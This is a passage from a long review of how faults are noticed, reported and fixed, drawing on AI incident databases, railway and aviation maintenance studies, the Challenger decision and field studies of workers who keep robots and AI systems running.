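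Like Eureka, these databases are searchable, but most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles about incidents, whereas Xerox technicians wrote up faults they had dealt with personally. The contributors therefore can't answer a reader's questions about the repair. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported over 70% of the incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the database has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The French technicians wanted to avoid rewarding quantity in this way, but the editors' checks on submissions should limit the damage.

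Engineers' informal talk in chat channels and on incident calls is probably closer to the technicians' breakfasts than any database is, but it is hard for an outsider to study. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, studies a public version of such talk, among users. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long pictures with Barack Obama's face at one end and the senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to see which face the site's automatic cropping would keep, and it kept McConnell's both times. Other people repeated the test with different faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*, and Twitter soon dropped the algorithm.

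Shaffer Shane argues that the complaint spread because the user had found a format that anyone could copy. But this is a single, successful case, and the test gave a repeatable result. When a fault in an AI agent is intermittent, most people who try to confirm a complaint will see nothing wrong and may conclude that the first person was mistaken.

### Who noticed, and how long it lasted

An on-call engineer reading about a fault elsewhere would want to know how somebody spotted it, because the same sign might be visible in their own system, and how long it lasted, to judge how far back to look for affected customers. Public databases record neither well. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the data fields of the AI Incident Database and of AIAAIC, a similar collection. The AI Incident Database had fields for the title,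 description, date, alleged developer and deployer, and the people harmed. AIAAIC also had fields such as the system's purpose and what triggered media coverage. Neither had a field for the person who first noticed the fault or for its duration.

A written description may contain these facts, but someone has to read every entry to find them. The recorded date doesn't help much either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases typically record the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event.

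*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) classified 480 cases from the AI Incident Database by who had detected them. Internal monitoring had detected 24, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings. The share of all faults that companies notice may be higher, because a fault that an engineer fixes quickly rarely gets into the news. According to the paper, the database probably under-represents such cases.

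Companies' own service records show a very different pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The two studies measure slightly different things, since the people in the second could be employees or customers. Neither percentage is the share of incidents that maintenance staff noticed. But the gap between the percentages suggests that news-based databases provide very little information about how often a company's own alarms and staff catch a fault early.

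*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates how long faults went undetected in 36 incidents that can be verified from public sources. In 19 of them no alert went off, and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Average detection times ranged from minutes or hours for infrastructure failures to months for the slowest type. The paper calls this a difference of six orders of magnitude, which seems too high, since a month is only about 43,000 minutes. A bigger weakness is that the paper includes only incidents with documented harm. Faults that last longer have more chance to do harm, so the sample probably overstates how long a typical fault goes unnoticed.

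Many faults never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues point out that someone must first detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record to somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Their example of a likely omission is a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world that penalises people in certain postcodes until the company replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) likewise finds that databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. For support staff, the difficult step may well be recognising the AI failure. If they correct two misdirected refunds and file them as billing errors, nobody looking for AI incidents will find them.

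### How far a story about a model can travel

The Brazilian copier shows how stories could help people who maintain AI agents. The technicians in São Paulo had never met the Canadian who wrote the tip, but they had the same type of machine. Companies that run agents on the same model have even more in common, since they share its faults. A story from one company could therefore warn hundreds of others if it includes the conditions, as the E053 story did with the new circuit board. For an agent, these would include the model version, the agent's instructions and the tools it could use.

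Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Orr's technicians all worked for Xerox, and when some in Minneapolis wanted Eureka before their turn, they copied the Canadian software without permission. But two engineers whose companies rent the same model may work for competitors, and their logs are full of customers' details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases hold mostly high-level information, and that outsiders can't analyse the reports that developers keep internally.

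New reporting laws will do little to change this. The EU's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues find no mandate for the authorities to pool the reports or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and very serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. The model's provider is therefore the only organisation likely to hear similar complaints from many customers. It could check the stories and pass them on, as Xerox's expert technicians did, but it may be reluctant to publicise its own faults.

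Stories about a model also go out of date. The E053 story corrected older knowledge. A technician who remembered only how the previous circuit board failed would have looked for a burnt board and found an undamaged one. But the technician could open the copier and see which board it had. An engineer who rents a model may be unable to check whether it has changed, and may keep using a workaround for a fault that no longer exists, or trust the agent with a task it no longer does well.

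Engineers can reduce this problem by recording the date and model version with every story, and by keeping the request that caused the fault so they can rerun it after an update. Someone has to do this work, and at Xerox the technicians had to keep pruning and updating Eureka in their own time.

Some stories should stay useful much longer. The story of the wrong toner did not depend on any one model of copier, and technicians told it to remind themselves that the people around the machine might be causing the trouble. If an agent repeated a refund because the billing system was slow to confirm the first one, an engineer's story about it would probably stay useful through several changes of AI model, since much of the cause is in the billing system.

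A collection of stories also gives a distorted picture of what goes wrong. Technicians never told war stories about routine faults, and in Orr's experience, the stranger the sequence of events, the better the story. Reporters presumably prefer strange events too. An agent that refunds one customer 400 times will make a good story, but one that underpays every tenth customer by a small amount may not, even if the underpayments add up to more than the refunds.

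Stories also tend to make causes seem neater than they were. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that the AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation safety, which encourages an emphasis on technical failure. An entry that blames the model may omit the manager who cut the support desk. Eureka's form had a space for the cause, which suited a fault like a dead dicorotron but was less suited to what technicians called shotgunning, or replacing parts until the problem went away. They disliked doing this because they learned nothing that would help next time. An engineer who restarts a group of agents and sees the graphs recover does not know the cause either. A note that the restart worked and nobody knows why would still be worth keeping, because the third such note in a month might persuade someone to investigate.

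## Studies of reporting and escalation in hazardous maintenance work

A note about an unexplained restart is useful only if someone writes it and someone else acts on it. Researchers have studied both steps in railways and aviation, where an unreported hazard can kill workers or passengers. A concern usually begins as a private doubt. The worker may mention it to a colleague, then either fix the problem quietly or file a report, which a manager must interpret. Workers drop concerns at each of these points, for different reasons.

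*Incident reporting or storytelling* (Sanne, 2008) follows Swedish railway technicians through most of these stages. Sanne spent five months in the field between 2000 and 2004, mostly in one town, where he carried equipment, served as a lookout for trains and later ran focus groups. A supervisor at the technicians' employer, Banverket Produktion, had noticed that they reported fewer incidents, in which nobody got hurt, than accidents, in which somebody did, and thought this couldn't be right.

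### Deciding that something happened

One technician replied to the supervisor that "it is difficult to know what constitutes an incident if nothing happens". Sanne had the same difficulty while walking along a single track with two technicians he calls Stellan and Sven. Sven shouted that a train was coming, the other two stepped clear, and about ten seconds later it passed them from behind. Sven had known about the train from a call with the dispatcher but hadn't told them. Stellan was expecting a later train from the other direction.

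The event was the closest call Sanne had experienced, and he told Stellan so. Stellan said he had had closer ones, and six months later he had trouble remembering it. Sanne counts the event as a breakdown because two of the three people on the track were wrong about where the trains were. The technicians had a case too, since ten seconds is the margin the lookout rule requires. But without reports of such events, nobody could say how often the margin was ten seconds or less.

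Fear of blame explains less of this silence than one might expect. Sanne cites a study by Van der Schaaf and Kanse at a Dutch chemical plant with a reputation for not blaming its staff. The study asked 21 employees to fill in a short form whenever they noticed an error of their own. They described 33 errors, but only five would have reached the plant's ordinary reporting system. The employees would have left the rest unreported mostly because they thought the errors had no lasting consequences or weren't relevant, not because they were ashamed or afraid. This is a small study of a single plant, but it suggests that a company could remove blame entirely and still hear about only a fraction of what its staff notice.

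### Telling a colleague

Someone who is sure that something is wrong may still not mention it. An aircraft engineer who specialised in electrical work told the Australian Transport Safety Bureau that colleagues had failed to secure an oil line. The engineer seemed to remember noticing this but kept quiet, because comments from electrical specialists on engines and airframes were unwelcome (ATSB, 2001).

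The Swedish technicians talked within their own team, even about things they hid from managers. Stellan and a colleague, Simon, were once straightening signal cabinets beside a line, with straps run across the rails to a fixed point on the other side. They had not asked the dispatcher to close the track, and a hill hid an approaching train. Both men threw themselves clear as it hit the straps. When managers came looking for whoever had left equipment on the line, Stellan showed no reaction.

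Stellan told this story in one of Sanne's focus groups, where colleagues laughed, coughed loudly and told Sanne to turn off the tape recorder. Asked why he hadn't reported the incident, Stellan said he had been a little ashamed, because "it was stupidly done too". His teammates helped by treating it as a one-off and mostly blaming Simon, who worked elsewhere and was about to leave.

Sanne thinks stories like this were useful, as they were among Orr's copier technicians. They taught people to take care and let someone who had made a mistake remain a respected member of the team. But the lesson was nearly always about vigilance or avoiding careless companions, and rarely about the planning offices that allowed too little time for track work. Technicians had almost no influence over planning, so it was reasonable for them to concentrate on what they could control. Still, a crew elsewhere in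 the country could make the same mistake with the same kind of cabinet without ever having heard of Stellan's.

### Fixing it and saying nothing

In 1998, the predecessor of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau sent a questionnaire to about 4,600 aircraft maintenance engineers, and 1,359 returned it. Hobbs and Williamson report the answers item by item in *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*. Most respondents (94%) held a licence to certify maintenance work. The questionnaire asked how often they had done certain things in the past year or so, on a scale from "never" to "very often". The table adds up their answers for seven of the 48 items.

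| What the engineer had done | At least "very rarely" | "Occasionally" or more |
|---|---|---|
| Not consulted the manual on a familiar job | 91% | 73% |
| Not documented a small job | 88% | 59% |
| Done a job a better way than the manual's | 80% | 47% |
| Ignored a minor defect because fixing it would delay an aircraft | 77% | 44% |
| Corrected a colleague's error without documenting it, to keep them out of trouble | 63% | 28% |
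| Signed for someone else's job without checking it | 58% | 30% |
| Skipped a required check or engine run for lack of time | 31% | 10% |

Of the respondents, 69% also thought it was sometimes necessary to bend the rules to get the job done. Only 38% believed their managers discouraged shortcuts, and the rest thought managers tolerated them or didn't know. One respondent complained that managers insisted on the procedures but "then they tell us not to be obstructive and to use common sense".

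The percentages are rough because they come from engineers' own accounts, and 71% of those who received the questionnaire didn't return it. They are also nearly thirty years old, although the US aviation regulator still called failure to follow procedures a "high-prevalence challenge" in a more recent report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Engineers who had been involved in an airworthiness problem in the past year reported more shortcuts than average. Shortcuts may have caused these problems, but rushed and poorly equipped workplaces could have produced both.

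Some departures from procedure probably make the work safer. The best field evidence is a 2008 study by Pettersen and Aase of line maintenance, the checks and repairs that keep an aircraft flying between major overhauls. Pettersen, McDonald and Engen (2010) report in *Rethinking the role of social theory in socio-technical analysis* that the fieldwork took place in a Norwegian airline maintenance department. Pettersen and Aase treat safety as something workers learn and maintain together through practical skill, help from colleagues and flexible problem-solving. Woodlock (2022), in *Procedural justice for all*, lists their work among studies that found informal practices make up for shortcomings in the formal rules.

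Pettersen and Aase also found that the informal practices were rooted in the formal safety systems, so their findings don't justify ignoring the manual. They argue that such practices depend on slack, meaning time and people to spare. An engineer with an hour to spare can work out why the written method doesn't fit this aircraft and ask a colleague to check the alternative, but one with ten minutes may make the same departure without doing either. Unless someone keeps a record, the two departures will look identical afterwards.

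A case in the Australian survey shows how a successful workaround can hide a larger problem. An engineer disconnected an electrical plug to make a job easier, which the manual didn't allow, and left a movable work stand next to it as a reminder to reconnect it. Somebody moved the stand, and the engineer remembered the plug only after getting home. The engineer then corrected the mistake by discreetly phoning a colleague.

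After that call, both the aircraft and its paperwork were in order. If the manual's method was awkward enough to tempt one engineer into a workaround, it would presumably tempt others, but the company had no way of knowing this. Companies mostly learn about problems from consequences such as late departures or damaged parts, which a good workaround prevents. If engineers on eight shifts each fix the same fault, nobody notices that it keeps recurring, because each engineer has seen it only once.

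According to the ATSB, respondents had officially reported 88% of the events in which an aircraft was damaged, but only half of the less serious ones, such as an error that somebody caught and corrected. The bureau's earlier research found that similar events had preceded most maintenance incidents, so the unreported half probably contained warnings of the more serious events.

### How a manager reads a report

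Stellan did report one of his close calls. In January 2000, he and a colleague, Samuel, went to fix a fault that made an empty section of track appear occupied on the dispatcher's screen. Technicians can normally protect themselves by clipping a wire between the rails, but here the clip would have hidden the fault they were looking for, so they relied on trains running slowly through the section. The fault then disappeared by itself, as such faults often do, and the dispatcher lifted the speed restriction, expecting the technicians to call before they walked onto the track. The technicians still expected slow trains. Samuel saw a bright light behind him and shouted, and both men jumped.

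Stellan concluded that they had been too eager to get the trains moving and that communication with the dispatcher had been poor. *Framing risks in a safety-critical and hazardous job* (Sanne, 2008) finds that technicians often justify risks to themselves as part of their service to the travelling public.

The safety officer who handled the report found only that the two men had broken a rule by failing to arrange exclusive use of the track. He asked whether they "knew the relevant regulations". The dispatch centre denied any part in the event and didn't investigate. Sanne accepts that the technicians broke the rule and that following it would probably have kept them safe. But the company could also have learned from the report that a dispatcher might remove people's only protection without telling them.

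Another technician, Helge, reported that his railcar had nearly hit a tractor on a track that a supervisor had told him was clear. The company temporarily took the supervisor off duty, who then harassed Helge. Other technicians complained that they never got to read the reports on events involving them. *Technicians' attitudes to report unsafe practices in aircraft maintenance* draws on interviews with 62 aircraft technicians. Many knew of unsafe practices but had not reported them, mainly because they feared a reprimand.

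### How the Challenger engineers came to accept damage

Managers can also take a warning seriously, study it and still end up ignoring it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineers worked for NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. They inspected used boosters after flights and had to decide whether what they found mattered, though they were not maintenance staff.

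1. The engineers started with a clear expectation, that hot gas would not damage the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had.
2. They investigated. Tests indicated that a ring could lose more rubber and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it. They formally accepted the damage as a tolerable risk.
3. Later flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm this judgement. When the engineers found worse damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, so the limit moved.
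4. The signs were ambiguous when they arrived. Some boosters came back damaged and others didn't, and no single flight forced a rethink.
5. Tight budgets and a crowded launch schedule made it ordinary to fly with known problems, and the summaries that reached senior managers omitted much of the doubt.

Vaughan concludes that NASA's managers followed their organisation's procedures for accepting risk and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. In following those procedures, they gradually came to treat a departure from the design as normal, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

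The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), that of the coldest earlier launch, because cold might stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged the data, which showed gas leaking past a ring on a warm flight too, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. On Vaughan's reading, years of accepted damage had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe and lacked the numbers to do so.

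The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. The damage had not become normal to everyone. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned in writing six months before the launch that a joint failure could cost lives, and the night before the launch the engineers objected and their managers overruled them. The same engineers had gone along with earlier launches after finding damaged rings, but normalization explains those launches better than the last one, in which worried engineers lost an argument to people with more authority.

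A second difficulty is that Vaughan began with a disaster and worked backwards. Organisations routinely accept small departures from design, and work that ends safely may contain just as many of them. Before an accident, it is hard to tell whether people are normalizing a danger or have discovered that the original limit was too cautious. Vaughan's account therefore explains well how people come to discount a warning, but it gives little help in identifying which accepted departures are dangerous.

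### What makes people report more

The usual way to get staff to report problems is to protect them from blame. Since 1976, a US aviation scheme has given people who file a report immunity from punishment for the rule they broke. EU law has a more limited version called "just culture". As Woodlock explains, it protects aviation staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

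Reports to the authorities in Sweden, Norway and Portugal have generally risen since the current EU regulation took effect in 2015. But the regulation also obliges people to report certain events, so the increase can't be credited to protection alone. Woodlock surveyed licensed engineers in the three countries and found that those who thought the reporting process fair were more likely to support the rules and the authorities. This association between attitudes doesn't show how many more reports a fair process brings in. An employer also can't promise protection from the courts. After an airliner crashed in Greece in 2005, a court there convicted a maintenance engineer of manslaughter, and the engineer was acquitted on appeal after an eight-year legal fight.

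Feedback may matter as much as protection. Sanne describes a study of British hospitals in which anaesthetists reported incidents on a form, discussed them at a meeting of their own department and agreed on how to prevent a repeat. They used this scheme routinely, and it had a noticeable effect on patient safety. They were reluctant to use the hospital-wide scheme because they didn't trust outsiders to understand why they had acted as they did. However, only the hospital-wide scheme could detect problems that several departments shared.

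In 2003, Banverket Produktion instead introduced reporting software that had worked well in Norway's offshore industry. Reports of incidents affecting trains increased, but reports of incidents that endangered the technicians themselves did not. The system's manager attributed the increase to pressure from senior management. Sanne also cites companies that reached between 20 and 80 incident reports per accident. The recommended methods include having colleagues investigate incidents, training people not to tease those who report, and letting employees hold managers to account for fixing causes. These measures are reasonable, but there was no comparison group to show which of them, if any, increased reporting.

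Unlike a report, stop authority doesn't depend on a manager reading anything. In Europe, an aircraft cannot return to service after maintenance until a licensed engineer signs a certificate that the work meets the rules. Woodlock (2022), in *Arbitrators of safety and authors of law*, points out that an engineer can therefore ground an aircraft by refusing to sign, whatever the airline prefers. A refusal also reports the problem in a way nobody can overlook, whereas a workaround lets the aircraft leave and removes the evidence.

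Measurements of the effects of stop authority are scarce, partly because an accident prevented by a justified refusal can't be observed. The Australian survey suggests that a recognised right to stop work doesn't remove the pressure to keep it moving. Nearly all the respondents held licences, yet 77% had ignored a minor defect in the past year because fixing it would have delayed an aircraft.

Even when reporting rises, the number of reports does not measure danger. Suppose a depot has 100 near misses in a year and its staff report 10% of them. The next year it has 60 and they report half. Reports have tripled, from 10 to 30, while near misses have fallen by 40%. A manager who sees only the reports will think the depot has become more dangerous. The British anaesthetists worried that many reports would make their department look unsafe and put jobs at risk.

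Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. An article in the air safety magazine HindSight (2023) adjusted voluntary US aviation reports for the size of each workforce and estimated that maintenance staff under-reported by about 96%, compared with about 50% for air traffic controllers. This is good evidence that maintenance staff file very few reports relative to their numbers, but it can't show how many hazards they saw. Report counts also don't measure severity. Hobbs (2008) thinks that the great majority of maintenance errors are inconsequential and a small proportion are serious threats, so a hundred reports may contain one serious error or none.

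### Which of these obstacles AI upkeep shares

The social obstacles plausibly also apply to people who maintain AI agents. An on-call engineer who restarts a group of agents and sees the graphs recover can also say that nothing happened. Support staff who suspect a fault in the agents may keep quiet, as the electrical specialist did, because the engineers regard the system as theirs. Fisher and Chung (2025) note in *The eyes and ears of the railway* that safety programmes often overlook frontline workers who deal with the public, and support desks could easily be overlooked in the same way. An engineer who wrote the agents' instructions also has a reason to correct a bad one quietly.

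Normalization may be easier with agents, because their behaviour varies from run to run. If one refund in a thousand goes to the wrong card and the team accepts that, two in a thousand will look like a small change from last month. To guard against this, engineers could choose an error rate at which they will stop the service and write it down before they see the next month's figures. The limit might be wrong, but someone would have to argue openly for moving it.

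AI maintenance also has a kind of workaround that the railway lacked. An agent that meets an error may try other routes until one works, which can hide the fault before anyone suspects it. But software usually records restarts, retries and changes to instructions automatically, so a company could count them without relying on staff to admit to them, if it keeps the logs and someone reads them. Engineers still have to write down why they suspect a restart was necessary, because the logs won't contain that.

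AI maintenance mostly lacks the institutions that surround aviation maintenance. An on-call engineer generally has no licence that an employer must respect, and a system can return to service without the engineer's signature. EU aviation law specifies which events people must report, while an engineer looking at a strange refund has no comparable list and must decide alone whether it is reportable. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates solely to improve safety, without assigning blame, and AI has few comparable bodies. The aircraft engineers had a licence and an independent investigator, and still left half of their less serious events unreported. It would be surprising if AI maintenance staff, with less protection and vaguer definitions of what to report, reported more.

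## Field studies of people who keep AI and robots working

Since 2020, a few researchers have studied people who look after AI systems, which none of the repair workers described so far did. The studies took place in settings such as a recycling plant, an airport and a hospital. Maintenance was rarely these people's main job. Their employers installed a robot or a model that needed more help than expected, and existing staff had to provide it.

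### Robots in waste work

For *Patchwork* (2023), Sarah Fox and colleagues did fieldwork at two US waste-industry sites during the COVID-19 pandemic. They use "patchwork" to mean the human labour that fills the gap between what AI is supposed to do and what it does.

*Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*, from Moody College of Communication, describes one site, a recycling plant with two sorting robots. The robots recognised valuable plastics, such as milk jugs, and picked them out by suction. A sorter had to stand beside them nearly all the time to collect what they dropped or missed, although in theory they worked alone. Samantha Shorey and Dominique Montiel Valle spent dozens of hours at the plant, and Montiel Valle went every week to talk to the sorters, most of whom spoke Spanish.

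The sorters checked the robots every ten minutes and had made their own tools for freeing stuck rubbish. According to Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), when a robotic arm jams, sorters do its work by hand so that the whole system doesn't shut down. At the plant, they reported faults to supervisors and the repair team. They apparently had no way to change how the robots recognised plastic, and the college's account mentions no contact between them and the manufacturer. Shorey describes the women as "basically co-designing AI", which seems too strong. They redesigned the work around the robots, but the robots would improve only if someone at the manufacturer heard about these changes.

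In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) followed the introduction of four floor-cleaning robots with ultraviolet disinfecting lamps at an airport in the US Rust Belt. They observed the airport for 20 months, held two half-hour workshops with 16 janitors in total, and shadowed two workers for four and a half hours each. They also interviewed managers, administrators and the supplier's staff. The supplier, which they call Northfield Robotics, provided the robots free and in return used the airport to test early versions of its software.

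The janitors saw robots stop abruptly and spill water. One janitor, Margaret, noticed that a robot with people on both sides might start jerking back and forth and continue after they had gone. Two shift managers showed the researchers where a robot had torn up rubber mats, hit a concession stand, and narrowly missed a shop entrance and some bar stools. Both managers believed these incidents came straight after remote software updates. Like Harry's suspicion about the railway switch, their belief rested on timing, and it was hard to check because the supplier didn't tell staff when it updated the software.

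Janitors who found a robot in trouble had to radio a shift manager, since only one or two managers had received dedicated training. The best trained, a mechanical engineer by background whom Kang and Fox call Antoni, still circled five of the 14 tasks on the official maintenance checklist as things nobody had taught him. Staff with access to the robots could restart them or put them away but couldn't redirect them. Administrators had decided to run the robots during the day, among the passengers, which the janitors thought was mostly for show.

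Staff got around some of the stoppages by emptying the water tank and taking off the scrubbers. The robot could then keep running with its lamp lit, and would have looked to a passing administrator as if it were working, but it no longer picked up any dirt.

The robots automatically notified the supplier's technician of breakdowns. But the technician came on Antoni's days off, and Antoni often couldn't tell whether anyone had dealt with a fault. So he parked the broken robot in a storage closet and laid a spare scrubber over the part that needed attention. If the scrubber had moved when he came back, he assumed somebody had looked at the robot. He couldn't learn from this what the technician had found or whether the fault would return.

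### Judging a model's warnings

Nurses at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina looked after the output of a system called Sepsis Watch. Its model estimated which emergency patients were developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call the nurses' efforts to fit the model into the hospital "repair work". The nurses were users as much as maintainers, but the system would have been of little use without that work.

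Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe a sepsis warning system that most of them had helped to build. An independently funded anthropologist did the fieldwork, with 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The model updated each patient's risk score every hour. A nurse watched the scores on an iPad and phoned the emergency doctor about every patient who scored above 60% or already met the criteria for sepsis. At that threshold, only about one in five high-risk warnings was correct. The team had a nurse relay the warnings because an earlier system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications.

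The nurses soon began to open a patient's record before phoning the doctor so that they could give the full clinical picture, a step the designers had not planned. They also took account of doctors' schedules and moods, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. But they could not explain the score. When doctors asked why the model had picked out a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

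The nurses had little formal power. They could not diagnose or treat sepsis, and they could not dismiss a warning without talking to the doctor. However, the information sheet for staff listed concerns raised by clinical staff as a reason to stop using the model. This is unusually close to giving nurses the authority to stop it, though the sheet's wording leaves unclear who would decide.

Operators at a German car plant had more control over the warnings they received. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a predictive-maintenance project in a chassis division with about 1,500 staff. When software detected unusual sensor readings, it warned the plant operator that a machine might be about to fail, and the operator decided whether the warning mattered.

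Early tests produced many false warnings, and each one required a walk to the machine. Operators coped by pooling the warnings and choosing which were urgent enough to inspect. When a warning proved false, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists could discuss the cause and have the thresholds changed. The company was still setting up the system, so the people who could change it were easy to reach. Managers worried that such changes would be hard to trace and considered allowing only selected users to make them.

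Herrmann identified 77 challenges from company documents and four long interviews. Only one interviewee was a plant operator, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of difficulty that arose than of how operators in general behaved. Pooling warnings is also risky, because an operator who skips the less urgent ones will never find out which of them were true unless a machine breaks down.

### Oversight of newer systems

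Maintenance staff for newer AI software often have nothing physical to inspect. Jorgensen and colleagues built Fabric, a repository that describes the oversight some of these systems are meant to have. The researchers sent more than 80 invitations over five months to find its 20 deployments, and diagrammed each workflow with the practitioner they interviewed.

In seven of the 20 deployments, a person led the work and could use or ignore the AI's output. In five, a person had to approve the output. Another four systems could act alone under certain conditions and otherwise handed the case to a person. An insurer's system, for example, could reject a simple claim by itself if its confidence was high enough, but a claims analyst decided the rest. In the last four, nobody could change the final output.

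Many of the organisations had bought their systems from other companies. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that this can make it hard to debug a failure, escalate it or get it corrected. Most interviewees could not name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI. Fabric records who may intervene but includes little about what those people notice, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't show whether the oversight works.

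A workflow diagram can also omit the work that makes a system usable. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's account of one university project. Its narrator, a staff member, wanted non-technical colleagues to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund. But the fund's transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once.

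The staff member privately wrote a short program that combined the records and summarised them in smaller files, which Copilot could then answer questions about. Copilot depended on this unofficial program, but to colleagues it would have looked like an AI tool that could handle the fund's data. The project had been meant to make people less dependent on technical staff. The staff member could change what went into the model but not the model itself, and the paper describes no report to Microsoft.

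In this study, one person examines their own experience using field notes and old emails. It is good evidence of how the workaround came about, since an outside observer might never have learned that the program existed. It is weaker evidence about the office politics. The narrator believes one manager was protecting his territory and a senior leader was using central approval to keep control, but the study includes neither person's account.

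Driverless taxis have remote assistants, who help when a car meets a situation its software can't resolve. Waymo's *Advice Not Control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 rides for each hour an assistant worked, so most rides presumably involve no assistant.

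Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that its remote assistants give advice only when the driving software requests it. So they are poorly placed to notice a mistake that the software doesn't register as a difficulty. They also have limited power to correct the car. The software can reject their suggestions, according to Interaksyon's (2026) version of a Reuters story. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training.

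Waymo develops the software and employs or contracts the assistants, so a problem they spot doesn't have to be reported to another company. But these are Waymo's own statements, and no researcher observed the assistants in person. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies and found large differences in assistants' qualifications and response times. The companies would not say how often assistants step in (Hawkins, 2026, *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene*).

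### How a local fix makes a system look better

Many of these workers improved the results managers saw without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose a sorting robot picks out 80 of every 100 valuable bottles and the human sorter beside it catches another 15. A manager who counts bottles at the end of the line gets 95 and may credit the robot with all of them. If the robot's count later drops to 70, the sorter can keep the total at 95 by catching 25. The only sign of the decline is that the sorter is working harder, which the plant probably doesn't measure.

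Similarly, administrators who judged the airport robots by hours in operation would count a robot without scrubbers as a success. At the university, each good answer from Copilot would have been evidence for buying more of the product, even though it had failed on the original data.

Hospital managers reported that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care, but according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered how much of this was due to the nurses. Their repeated calls may have kept sepsis in doctors' minds, whatever the model contributed. If so, a hospital that bought the model without paying for the nurses might see much less benefit. To find out, someone would have to compare wards where nurses phone about patients the model picks with wards where they phone about patients they pick themselves.

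Not all such work is concealment, though. The Duke team designed the nurse's phone call into the system. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that robotaxis should be judged by whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is the right test for a passenger, but a company that plans to double its fleet without hiring more assistants, and its regulator, also need to know how much of the safety comes from the assistants.

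None of these studies measured a system with and without its workers' fixes, so they can't show how much better the fixes made the system look. The mechanism is still plausible, and it can contribute to the normalization of deviance, because when somebody always fixes a fault, it soon seems like part of the job.

### Corrections that reached the developers

Local fixes sometimes lead to wider changes. At Duke, a small group of nurses used the system for a month, and the team took their feedback to a committee that included emergency doctors, nursing leaders and IT staff, which made a handful of changes to the workflow. A month later the team launched a new version of the interface, again based on feedback. The developers had agreed to keep maintaining what they had built, and they kept a 55-inch screen in their office showing the model's current scores.

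These changes improved the workflow and the interface, but Sendak and colleagues do not report that the nurses' experience changed how the model calculated risk. The researchers were also assessing their own product, and a less successful project might not have produced a paper.

Herrmann's second case is a pump manufacturer whose customer service staff monitor pumps at customers' sites. Some unusual readings are harmless, so technicians and data analysts examine each one together, and their decisions can lead to changes in the monitoring software. The analysts also meet the software's developers every week. Roosevelt Forward reports that government office workers who spotted mistranslations in permit and benefit applications supplied knowledge that went into improving the AI models. That example comes closest to a worker's correction changing a model, but the article gives few details.

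At Duke, the car plant and the pump manufacturer, the people who noticed problems worked for the same organisation as the people who could change the system. Duke and the pump manufacturer also held regular meetings where the two groups, or their representatives, discussed problems. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of having one employer.

The airport case suggests that access to the supplier isn't enough. Northfield had a technician who visited the site, automatic fault reports and a strong reason to learn from its test customer, but Antoni still lacked an answer. He wanted only notice of how the robots' routes and behaviour might change, not the technical details of each update. The technician thought the biggest challenge was "getting people accustomed to the equipment", and a supplier who takes that view may well treat a reported fault as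 a request for more training.

### What a study of floor robots can show about agents

The evidence comes from a handful of workplaces, which the researchers did not choose at random. Kang and Fox wanted to recover workers' stories that managers' accounts had left out, and Shorey wanted to offer "a counter narrative that pushes against the hype". Those aims are legitimate, but they lead researchers to places where problems are already visible. Ethnographers are unlikely to study a robot that cleans a warehouse every night without incident. The studies therefore show how people compensate for faulty systems, but not how many systems need this work.

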